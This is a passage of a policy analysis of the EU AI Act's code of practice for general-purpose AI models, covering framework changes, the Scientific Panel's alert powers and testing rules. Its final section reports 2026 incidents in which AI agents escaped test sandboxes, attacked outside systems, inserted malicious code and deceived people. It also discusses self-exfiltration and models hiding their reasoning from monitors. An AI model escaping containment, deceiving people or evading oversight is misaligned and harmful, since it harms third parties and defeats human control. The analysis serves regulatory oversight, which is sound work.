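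The company does not have to warn its competitors, who may be using the same test. The recitals recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but do not require it. Unless the company publishes its finding or the AI Office passes it on, each competitor has to discover the problem for itself.

### Details that cannot move

Some parts of the chapter are fixed until someone revises it, most clearly its description of outside attackers. Companies must protect their models from theft by these "non-state external threats", which are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have several months, up to EUR 1 million and substantial attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

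The glossary's definition of an attacker made the requirement concrete in 2025, but it measures attackers by their number of human experts and their budget in euros. Better AI agents let the same number of people do more with the same budget. Three criminals whose agents did the work of fifty professionals would be stronger than the attacker in the glossary, but the definition would not clearly cover them.

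The company could not ignore such a group, because Measure 6.1 also requires it to consider insiders and "other expected threat actors", and to take account of what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The ten-person team is therefore a minimum. Beyond that minimum, the company writes its own description of the attacker, so the part of the rule that anyone can check matters less as attackers improve.

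Other fixed details are likely to last longer. Companies must encrypt stored models with at least 256-bit security, check every six months who has access to them, and send a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Measure 6.2 lets a company replace a listed security technique with another that achieves the same objective. An inspector can check a number quickly, whereas deciding whether a test was state-of-the-art may take several experts and a long discussion, so it makes sense to keep some fixed numbers in the code, provided that somebody updates the important ones.

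### Whether companies can loosen their own frameworks

A company that can tighten its framework by itself can also weaken it. Anthropic's July 2026 version, for example, sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of AI progress. That baseline is in the past, so the threshold does not rise as progress speeds up.

Suppose Anthropic now raised the figure from two to three. The EU code has no rule against weakening a framework, and the company would not need the AI Office's permission. It would need to show that the new version was still at least state-of-the-art and that its tiers still kept the risks acceptable. Under Measure 1.3, it would also have to add a changelog explaining why it made the change. It would have to give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming the new version.

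The changelog duty makes it hard for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed. The company has to give its reasons to a regulator that can demand more information and impose fines. But the new version can take effect before the AI Office has read it. The public may see even less, since Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Some companies voluntarily publish more. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI outlined how its work fits the code shortly before enforcement began. The outline helps readers, but it is the company's own description of its compliance.

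A changelog also records only edits. Cotra, the METR researcher, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold when the company was still saying this might happen soon. Whoever was right, a company can gain as much time by interpreting its threshold generously as by raising it, without having an edit to explain. The yearly assessment must cover any failure to follow the framework, but a company that believes it is below the threshold has no failure to report. Employees who disagree can now go to the regulator, since the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes. The chairs had recommended such a dedicated channel in July 2025.

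Some frameworks include "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow in advance for safety measures to be loosened. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes these clauses as covering cases in which a company might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that if a rival's model already gives dangerous help, a second one adds little risk, and a careful company that holds back only loses its place in the market.

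This argument has some force for a single company and a single danger, but it works badly as a general rule. The second model may add more risk than expected, for example if the authorities later take the first off the market. Each company that lowers its protections also gives the others a reason to lower theirs. If enough did, the weaker approach could become best practice, which the glossary defines as what providers accept. The company would at least have to defend its decision, because every Model Report must contain a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

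### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office gave its view of these clauses to the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. Companies that had signed the code founded the taskforce on 30 January 2026. According to the European Commission, the taskforce is meant to help companies apply the code coherently.

The Taskforce has discussed several duties that the code leaves open, including those on forecasting when a company's models will reach a higher risk tier and on harmful manipulation, one of the four named risks. The code allows companies to give ranges or probabilities in their forecasts and to draw on joint forecasts, so they can reasonably ask how precise they have to be.

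The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with post-market monitoring, the duty to keep watching a model after its release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented ways to supplement pre-release tests with information on how people use a model. This information can help keep assessments current, because real use can reveal a risk that an old test misses.

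At this meeting, the AI Office also said companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The chapter's measures do not mention such clauses, so the AI Office had given signatories new guidance just over a year after the code's publication, without requiring any new signatures.

### The study of Commitment 8

The Commission's October 2026 report on who answers for risk inside a company is a more formal kind of interpretation. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. According to the Commission's summary, the report uses the ordinary methods of EU law, starting with the literal meaning, then considering the surrounding text and related law, and finally the purpose of the rule. It also applies the principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter meaning that a rule should be read so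 that it has a practical effect.

The report also notes that the three measures in Commitment 8 reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. Drawing on those industries partly fixes the circular definition in the glossary, because AI companies do not decide what counts as good practice there. This works better for management than for model tests. Other industries have long experience of separating the people who run a business from those who check its risks, but they have no established test for whether a language model can help build a weapon.

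Measure 8.1 already describes one arrangement that is presumed to satisfy it, in which, for example, a board committee oversees the risks and the executive who monitors them does not also run research or products. The report's checklist is not binding, but companies may come to treat it as binding, because any company that departs from it can expect to be asked why.

### Hired evaluators

The AI Office also pays outside specialists to develop its own means of assessing models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the tender for this work at EUR 9.08 million, divided into six lots. Four lots cover the four risks named in the code, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, calls for contractors to hold workshops on how each risk might arise,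 propose thresholds and develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission.

Keeping the tools private should help them last, because companies cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, or adjust it until it passes. The AI Office can also use private tests to check the results that companies report. Private tests can still become too easy as models improve, but the AI Office can replace its own tests without signatories' agreement.

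The contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists the other members as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Over three years, the consortium will test models and regularly brief the Commission on new models, risks, safeguards and incidents. These briefings could provide some of the scanning that the code's chairs found missing in 2025, at least for one kind of risk. The contract runs past July 2027, so its results should be available for the first review of the code.

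The Commission hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, to work on loss-of-control risk. According to the Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, it awarded the contracts in late 2025 for building tools to help officials judge how the risk is changing. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to Mätzler.

Few specialists work in this field, and many have several roles. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR, describes a pilot in which METR assessed loss-of-control risks from models made by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR therefore helps the regulator prepare to judge companies whose cooperation METR needs for its own research. Technopolis Group, which won the contract on sociotechnical risks, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code. GovAI is a subcontractor in FAR.AI's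 consortium and has separately recommended changes to how companies report biological risks.

None of this is improper in itself, and the overlap helps because people who have tested models inside companies know which tests have stopped working. The code requires independent evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company whose model they test. The AI Office should apply a similar rule to its own contractors and publish their other clients. Otherwise a small group could come to define the state of the art, test companies against it and advise on the next code.

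### Guidance without consultation

Companies can object that these flexible methods let the AI Office change a signatory's duties without consulting anyone. The code drew on more than 1,600 written submissions, but the AI Office can express a view at a Taskforce meeting without inviting any. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes an assurance that the code helps companies meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". If the code cannot add duties, an official reading of it should not add any either.

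The AI Office's position on marginal-risk clauses is a good test of whether it is interpreting the code or adding to it. A company that wrote such a clause in 2025 may have thought it could decide when to use it. The AI Office could reply that it has added nothing, because Measure 4.2 always required companies to proceed only if a model's risks were acceptable, and a competitor's carelessness does not make them acceptable. That is a fair reading, though a company could answer that a risk that exists anyway does not stem from its own model.

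Signatories agreed to some of this. The recitals call for the chapter to be interpreted according to its purpose because AI is developing rapidly. A company that thinks the AI Office has gone too far can leave the code, or challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the Act means. Companies would not necessarily be better off if the AI Office said nothing. Each would have to guess what "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" meant, and some would learn the AI Office's opinion only when it opened a case against them.

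These replies justify giving guidance, but not skipping consultation. The Commission consulted on its general guidelines and still published them within months. It could do the same for any interpretation that significantly changes what companies have to do. In an emergency, it could publish first and ask for comments afterwards.

Outsiders have more reason to complain than signatories do. Companies in the Taskforce can argue with the AI Office directly, while researchers and campaigners have to rely on accounts such as CADE's, which cover the July meeting in a few paragraphs. An informal interpretation can also weaken a duty, and the people most likely to object don't attend the meetings. Detailed public minutes would let them respond before such an interpretation became settled practice.

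## The EU's Scientific Panel and its power to raise alerts

The 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel have one formal channel to the AI Office, the "qualified alert", which is a reasoned warning about a particular model. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel has no similar procedure for reporting that a measure in the EU code has stopped working.

### Tasks

Article 68 of the AI Act created the panel to support enforcement. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces, the panel advises and supports the AI Office, "in particular" by:

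- alerting it to possible systemic risks from general-purpose models
- helping to develop methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks
- advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class
- helping to develop other tools and templates

The national authorities that police AI products can also ask for the panel's help. The list of the panel's tasks does not mention codes of practice, but the words "in particular" allow for tasks that are not on it.

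Article 68 left the details to a second legal act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out who can join the panel, how members work and what happens to an alert.

### Members

The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, if suitable candidates apply. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for candidates with a PhD or equivalent experience and set a deadline of 14 September 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after the deadline, when the code was almost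 eleven months old.

The European Commission lists 49 members from the EU, Iceland and Norway and 11 from other countries, one below the limit for that second group. No member is from Liechtenstein, presumably because no suitable candidate applied. Most members work at universities, and the rest for independent research organisations, civil society groups or bodies linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian AI policy specialist, as vice-chair.

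Four panel members were among the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the EU code: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know what each measure was supposed to achieve, which would help them judge whether it still does. But they would be judging their own work, so someone else should probably lead any assessment of the chapters they drafted.

The first members serve until about June 2028, so they should be in office for the first review of the code, due by July 2027, and have about a year's experience by then.

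### Independence

During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with such a company if the contract could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and update the declaration when something changes. The Commission publishes the declarations with members' biographies and can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. Article 68 also forbids members to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission.

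The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally and does not clearly cover someone whose employer tests models for a developer. The panel includes several people from the small field of AI evaluation. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hjalmar Wijk has worked on evaluations at METR. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the consortium that the AI Office pays to develop tests for weapons risks. If the panel recommended particular evaluation methods, some members could be recommending their own organisations' work.

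The regulation deals with part of this problem by requiring the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work to members. If the Commission hires a member to evaluate a model, it must take that person off any panel task on which the job could affect their judgement. However, the regulation has no rule on when members must abstain from a vote. It leaves this to the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel adopts by majority.

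The regulation singles out only ties to AI companies. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the three groups whose open letter in November 2026 called for full enforcement of the code. A company that received an unfavourable finding from the panel might object to that, just as a campaigner might object that Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton once worked at OpenAI. Neither objection is strong, because a ban on every past or indirect connection would exclude most people who have tested a frontier model, and the panel needs them. With 60 members and a majority vote for alerts, a few members who share an interest also cannot issue one alone.

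### How the panel works

Most of the panel's work starts with a request from the AI Office. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, after consulting the chair. National authorities must send their requests through the AI Office, which decides within two weeks whether the panel's help is necessary and proportionate. Members can also start work on their own initiative.

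The panel's rules of procedure must set out how it carries out its tasks and how it votes. The regulation does not prescribe a vote for ordinary opinions, and the rules can include a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

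To get information from a company, the panel must ask the Commission to demand it, through a rapporteur who has the support of at least a third of the members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, and must give reasons if it refuses.

If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors can read them, for a limited time and after explaining how they will keep them safe. The AI Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security risk.

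These restrictions protect companies' secrets, and a company may be more forthcoming if three people will read its documents instead of 60. But an alert needs the support of at least 31 members, so at least 28 of them would be voting on evidence they had not seen, relying on what the rapporteur could tell them without breaching confidentiality.

A second difficulty for alerts that members start themselves is that only an appointed rapporteur can request company information, and the Commission does not have to appoint one. Without a rapporteur, the members would have to build their case from public sources, their own tests and anything people brought to them.

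If three panel members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence from companies, researchers or others. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions.

| Action | Support needed from the 60 members | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing with outsiders | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for information from a company | A rapporteur, authorised by at least 20 | The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request |
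| Issue a qualified alert | At least 31 | The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete alert |
| Publish an opinion that a measure is out of date | Not fixed in the regulation | No duty to reply |

### A qualified alert, step by step

Suppose a panel member at a university finds that a new style of prompt makes a widely used model give practical help with producing a dangerous virus. The member tells the company, which replies that its safeguards are adequate.

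The member first needs one of the two grounds for an alert in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The virus case fits the first ground. A reasonable suspicion is enough, so the panel does not have to prove that anyone could really make the virus. The first ground also covers models outside the systemic-risk class.

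Panel members may start preparing an alert at any time without permission from the AI Office. Nobody outside the panel can start one, although a researcher or a company employee could bring evidence to a member.

The draft then goes to a vote. The regulation requires at least a simple majority of all the panel's members, not just those who vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. If 40 people took part, 31 of them, or more than three-quarters, would have to agree. The panel can add more specific procedures in its own rules but cannot lower this threshold.

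An alert must contain a point of contact at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant, such as the results of members' own tests. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can correct or withdraw it later.

The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert once the alert is complete. It can ask for more information before deciding, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask, so a disputed case could take much longer than two weeks.

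The AI Office then either closes the alert or launches one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. It must inform the member states, through the AI Board, before launching a measure. These measures allow the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model and ask the company to take action, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties. If the AI Office launches a measure, three panel members advise the Commission on it.

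The AI Office does not have to explain a decision to close an alert, even though the same regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses a much smaller request, such as one for a company's documents. It must also report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for information, but not on the alerts it closes. An alert supported by 31 experts could therefore be closed without the member states or the public hearing of it.

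The Commission can also use these powers without an alert. In the autumn of 2026, for example, the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. An alert adds a formal judgement by independent scientists and a deadline for the AI Office to respond, but the AI Office does not have to agree.

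### Whether the panel can flag an outdated measure

No text gives the panel a formal power to flag an outdated measure. Both grounds for an alert in Article 90 concern a model. The requirement that an alert identify a contact at the company concerned also suggests that alerts are not meant for measures in the code, since a measure does not belong to a single company.

Suppose that five signatories use the same test of dangerous biological knowledge and their newest models all score near the maximum. A panel member realises that the test can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. This matters to anyone who relies on the code, but it only removes a reason for thinking that the five models are safe and does not show that any of them poses a concrete risk. The panel could run a better test on each model and send an alert for each bad result. Without those results, it would struggle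 to meet the conditions in Article 90.

Under a wide reading of Article 90, the panel could argue that a model poses a concrete risk simply because its maker can no longer measure its dangers. The AI Office might accept this if there were other evidence that the model was very capable. As a general method it would be clumsy, because the AI Office would be using its powers against individual companies that had followed the code.

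The panel can still give an opinion. Under Article 68, it supports the "implementation and enforcement" of the Act for general-purpose models, and the code is the main tool for both. Recital 151, as reproduced in Springlex's *Recital 151 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024), specifically mentions support for the AI Office's monitoring. Since the list of tasks is open and members can start work themselves, the panel could reasonably adopt an opinion that a measure was out of date and explain what should replace it. The secretariat would then normally have to publish the opinion.

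Such an opinion would give the AI Office a good reason to open a triggered review. The panel is well placed to document the changes in technology and risk that the Commission accepts as reasons for an update. But the AI Office would not have to reply or start a review, and no deadline would apply.

So the EU has a deadline for responding to a warning about one model, but none for a warning that a safety test has stopped working for all models. The drafters may have had good reason for this, since they wrote Article 90 before the code existed, and a dangerous model is more urgent than an outdated document. But if a measure fails and nobody repairs it, companies may unknowingly release dangerous models, and the panel would have to find each one separately.

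### Indirect routes into the code

The panel has three other ways to influence what the code requires.

Recital 116 makes consulting the panel on a new code optional, but failing to consult it in 2027 would be hard to defend. The panel did not exist when the first code was drafted, so the AI Office had to recruit experts separately. The panel now has 60 experts with published declarations of interest, and asking them which measures are outdated would be quicker than another open consultation with more than 1,000 participants. Asking only the panel would also bring in fewer points of view, so it suits technical corrections better than questions about how much risk is acceptable.

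The panel's advice on evaluation methods could have a more immediate effect. If the panel published an opinion that a common test no longer worked and a better one was available, a company could hardly still claim that the old test met the code's state-of-the-art standard.

This route would also make the code's definition of the state of the art less circular, because a public judgement from scientists outside the companies would give the AI Office a firmer basis for challenging a weak method. But it works only for measures that refer to the state of the art, so the panel could not use it to update the code's fixed description of an outside attacker.

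Measure 2.1 is the only one of the three routes that places a duty on signatories to consider what the panel tells them. When a company looks for systemic risks beyond the four that the code names, it must:

1. compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic
2. analyse the characteristics of those risks, such as how fast they could spread or whether the harm could be reversed
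3. decide on this basis which of them are systemic

In the first step, the company must consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, whether they publish it or send it directly. If the panel warned that models were learning to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, every signatory would have to consider that warning when it next identified risks.

Taking information into account is a modest duty. A company can consider a warning and conclude that the risk does not apply to its model or is not systemic. It must be prepared to defend this conclusion, which would be harder if the panel had set out detailed evidence. A company that never mentioned the warning would be in a much weaker position.

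The measure also does not specify what counts as information from the panel. A published opinion clearly counts, and a newspaper interview with one member presumably does not. A draft that a working group shares at a hearing might or might not count. To resolve this, the panel could state in its rules of procedure which documents it intends signatories to consider under Measure 2.1.

Measure 2.1 is useful when the code omits a risk, which is the hardest kind of gap to fill by other means. It does little for an outdated number, because it covers how risks are identified and does not change what other measures require. Of the four ways a measure can become outdated, the panel therefore has a reasonable indirect way to address two, outdated tests and new risks. It can also raise an alert when a failed safeguard makes a particular model dangerous. Only a revision can update a fixed number in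 the code.

### The first six months

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article began to apply, which gave the panel its power to send alerts. No qualified alert had become public by early December. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions none. The panel could have sent one confidentially, since the regulation does not expressly require anyone to publish alerts. But the panel was appointed recently, so its members more likely have not voted on one.

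The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This was faster than the official procedure, which needs a rapporteur and the support of 20 members. The AI Office was already writing to the companies and had good reason to want the panel's advice. It might be less receptive if members wanted to investigate something its staff considered unimportant, and the formal right to raise alerts would then matter more.

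On 23 November, the members met in person for the first time. They discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The first of these five areas covers methods for measuring the four risks that the code names, and the other four correspond closely to the risks themselves. Reviewers of the code will need this knowledge in 2027. None of the areas is about the code itself, but the AI Office also invited members to suggest topics for future work. An obvious topic would be a list of measures that are already out of date. If the panel finished the list by spring 2027, the AI Office could use it in the first review.

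The panel's leaders have also begun to meet the Act's other advisory bodies. Uuk reports that the chair and vice-chair met the Advisory Forum on 16 November and discussed links between the bodies. Two days later, the chair informed the AI Board about the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). These contacts could help the panel press for a change to the code. The Board gives its opinion on whether a revised code is adequate, so a government that knew of the panel's concerns could ask the Commission what it had done about them.

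### Time, pay and dependence on the AI Office

Panel members have other jobs. The regulation provides fees for rapporteurs and contributors when the AI Office requests a task, but not for work that members start themselves. Members would therefore have to prepare alerts, and any unrequested opinions on the code, in their own time. Scientists often do unpaid work, such as reviewing papers, and some employers would support it. Still, the arrangement makes it easier for members to answer the AI Office's questions than to raise issues themselves.

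The AI Office also has a role at almost every other stage. It provides the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation and decides whether to renew members' terms. The AI Office judges the alerts, including any that imply its own staff missed something.

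This arrangement has practical advantages. Part-time experts need staff who can organise meetings, handle confidential documents and turn scientific findings into legal steps. An entirely separate secretariat would take time to set up and might hear less about the AI Office's plans. Members also have some protection against pressure, because they can prepare an alert without permission, their declarations are public, and professors with permanent posts do not depend on the Commission for a living.

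The AI Office's capacity is a more immediate limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The panel adds expertise that the unit would struggle to hire, but it also creates work, because the AI Office has to assess every alert and information request within two weeks. If 60 experts found many problems at once, a small team could easily fall behind, and it could gain time simply by asking for more information.

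Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether any of this is happening. Some secrecy is necessary, because an alert about a virus might contain the prompt that produced the dangerous answer, and publishing it before the company fixed the problem would help attackers. The AI Office could avoid that danger by publishing each year how many alerts it received, how long it took to decide on them and how many it closed without action. These figures would reveal no company secrets, though the office might have to delay some details in a year with only one alert.

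### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is another attempt to give governments independent scientific advice about AI. Governments asked for it after the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, who sits on the EU panel, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the first edition in January 2025, and a second full edition followed in February 2026.

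The International AI Safety Report soon proved too slow as a yearly publication, so two short "key updates" followed in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. The updates could describe an industry-wide problem, such as tests that had become too easy for models, without linking it to one company or needing a regulator's permission. They relied mainly on published research, so anyone could check the evidence.

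Governments and companies don't have to act when the report is updated, though companies may need to consider the update's findings when they decide what is state-of-the-art. Measure 2.1 allows the AI Office to endorse other initiatives, and signatories must take information from endorsed initiatives into account. Without such an endorsement, the report's authority rests only on the people who wrote it.

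The EU could combine the report's broad scope with the deadline that applies to alerts. The AI Office could promise to answer any published panel opinion on the code within, say, two months, and say whether it will issue guidance, open a review or do nothing. This would not require amending the AI Act, because the AI Office would only be making a commitment about its own work. It would still make the final decision, as it does with alerts.

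Companies might worry that such a promise would lead to constant revision. The panel could reduce that risk by requiring the same majority for these opinions as for alerts, so that no single member could turn a preferred test into an official demand. The AI Office could also reject a proposal if its benefit was too small to justify changing the rules. If the Office published the refusal and its reasons, companies would at least know that the existing measure still applied, and the next reviewers could check the reasoning.

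## The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 as a test of the EU code

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) Both companies had signed the EU code, which names loss of control as one of four risks. The incidents were the code's first serious test, about a year after its publication.

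### What happened

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both cases were public by 25 August, when *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says* (Borak, 2026) referred to hacking incidents involving the two companies.

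It is unclear how many other incidents there were. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such cases, mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit and access to a Medicare portal in connection with OpenAI's agents. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has spoken of agents that inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer.

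The effect on Europe is also uncertain. Three AI policy groups referred to attacks on European IT systems in their November open letter to EU leaders. The Commission was less sure and asked both companies whether the incidents had affected the EU.

### The EU's response

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers | |
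| 24 August | First formal requests for information, to several companies | 22 |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson raises the possibility of recalling models | 18 |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting; the press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | 28 |
| 14 October | Virkkunen describes the AI Office's requests in a speech in Dublin | 5 |
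| 25 November | The Commission announces that the panel has contributed questions | 42 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January | 9 |

The August requests went to makers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Constantin, the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so the AI Office was asking about containment roughly three weeks after it gained its powers.

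The Commission's tone sharpened in September. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The Scientific Panel met the same day, at least ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed the incidents, recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) and the "monitorability" of models, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

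The panel contributed its questions after that meeting, so they probably belonged to a second round. The European Commission lists three subjects: all containment breaches by models, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. In early December it was still assessing the replies. If it finds a breach of the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

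Three weeks is quick for a regulator to start using new powers. But by the time of Bloomberg's report, 124 days had passed since 2 August without a formal investigation. If the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four months, it doubled once in that time.

Most of these steps targeted individual companies, so they gave other signatories no instructions for containing an agent during a test, which guidance could provide. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said regulators were advising companies on how to validate their models and how much time to allow for it. The emergency updates that the code's chairs proposed would probably not have applied, because they were meant to prevent large-scale, irreversible harm.

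### Loss of control as a named risk

The code defines the risk adequately. Appendix 1.4, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks a third party fits the definition because nobody is reliably directing it, even if staff could still have shut it down.

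The incidents fit less well under cyber offence, another of the four named risks. The appendix describes that risk mainly as models helping human attackers, for example by "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but in the summer's incidents the model itself was the attacker. A company that tested only how much its model could help a criminal would have learned little about what the model might do on its own.

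Another appendix partly makes up for this by listing "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can create systemic risk. Lawlessness here means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. A future revision could add a sentence to the definition of cyber offence to cover attacks by a model that no human attacker is directing.

Loss of control is one of the code's four named risks, so every signatory must write scenarios for how it could happen and define measurable tiers of capability. A company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks other than those four. Requiring a measurable tier is much easier than finding a test that would have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. Better wording in the code would not solve that problem, because the limit is scientific.

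### Testing before release

The timing of the code's risk assessment is a bigger problem. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". Earlier in development, companies have to run only "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gains new tools. These evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the code's standards for rigorous testing.

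This order works if the main danger comes from people using the model after its release, but less well if the tests themselves are dangerous. To discover everything a model can do, testers must give it the kind of tools it would have in real use. Where appropriate, they must also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards. A capable agent under these conditions may be more dangerous than the finished product, and the company has not yet finished assessing whether the risk is acceptable.

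Safety during testing therefore depends heavily on containment, for which the code has only one specific provision. Appendix 4.4 requires sandboxes, closed environments that isolate a model from other systems. Their stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's secure storage. But an agent can attack an outside organisation without moving its weights. The code's wider security commitment also concerns unauthorised release, access and theft.

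Read literally, these provisions would allow a sandbox that keeps the model's weights in but lets the agent reach other people's computers. A company would struggle to defend such a sandbox, because Measure 4.2 allows a company to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the measure does not specify how isolated a test environment must be, who should monitor it or how quickly staff must be able to stop a test.

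The code therefore lacks a specific measure on containment during testing. The AI Office could start with guidance on what acceptable risk means for a test of a capable agent. This guidance would need no new signatures, and the next revision of the code could then turn the parts that worked into a measure.

### Models in development and internal use

Several of the code's measures mention models that a company uses without releasing them. The complaint cited in the first section, that the code does not deal with risks from such models, therefore goes too far. A safety framework must take into account the models a company is developing or using, as well as those it has released. The glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". A Model Report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

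The complaint is stronger about deadlines, because most of them depend on a release. A company must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The yearly framework assessment is timed from the same date. If a company used a powerful model for a year in its own research and never released it, the AI Office might never receive a report on that model.

It is also unclear how much the AI Act itself covers, since it exempts research activities. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption includes testing. But Virkkunen told an interviewer that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of the most capable models. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources were closer to Virkkunen's view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

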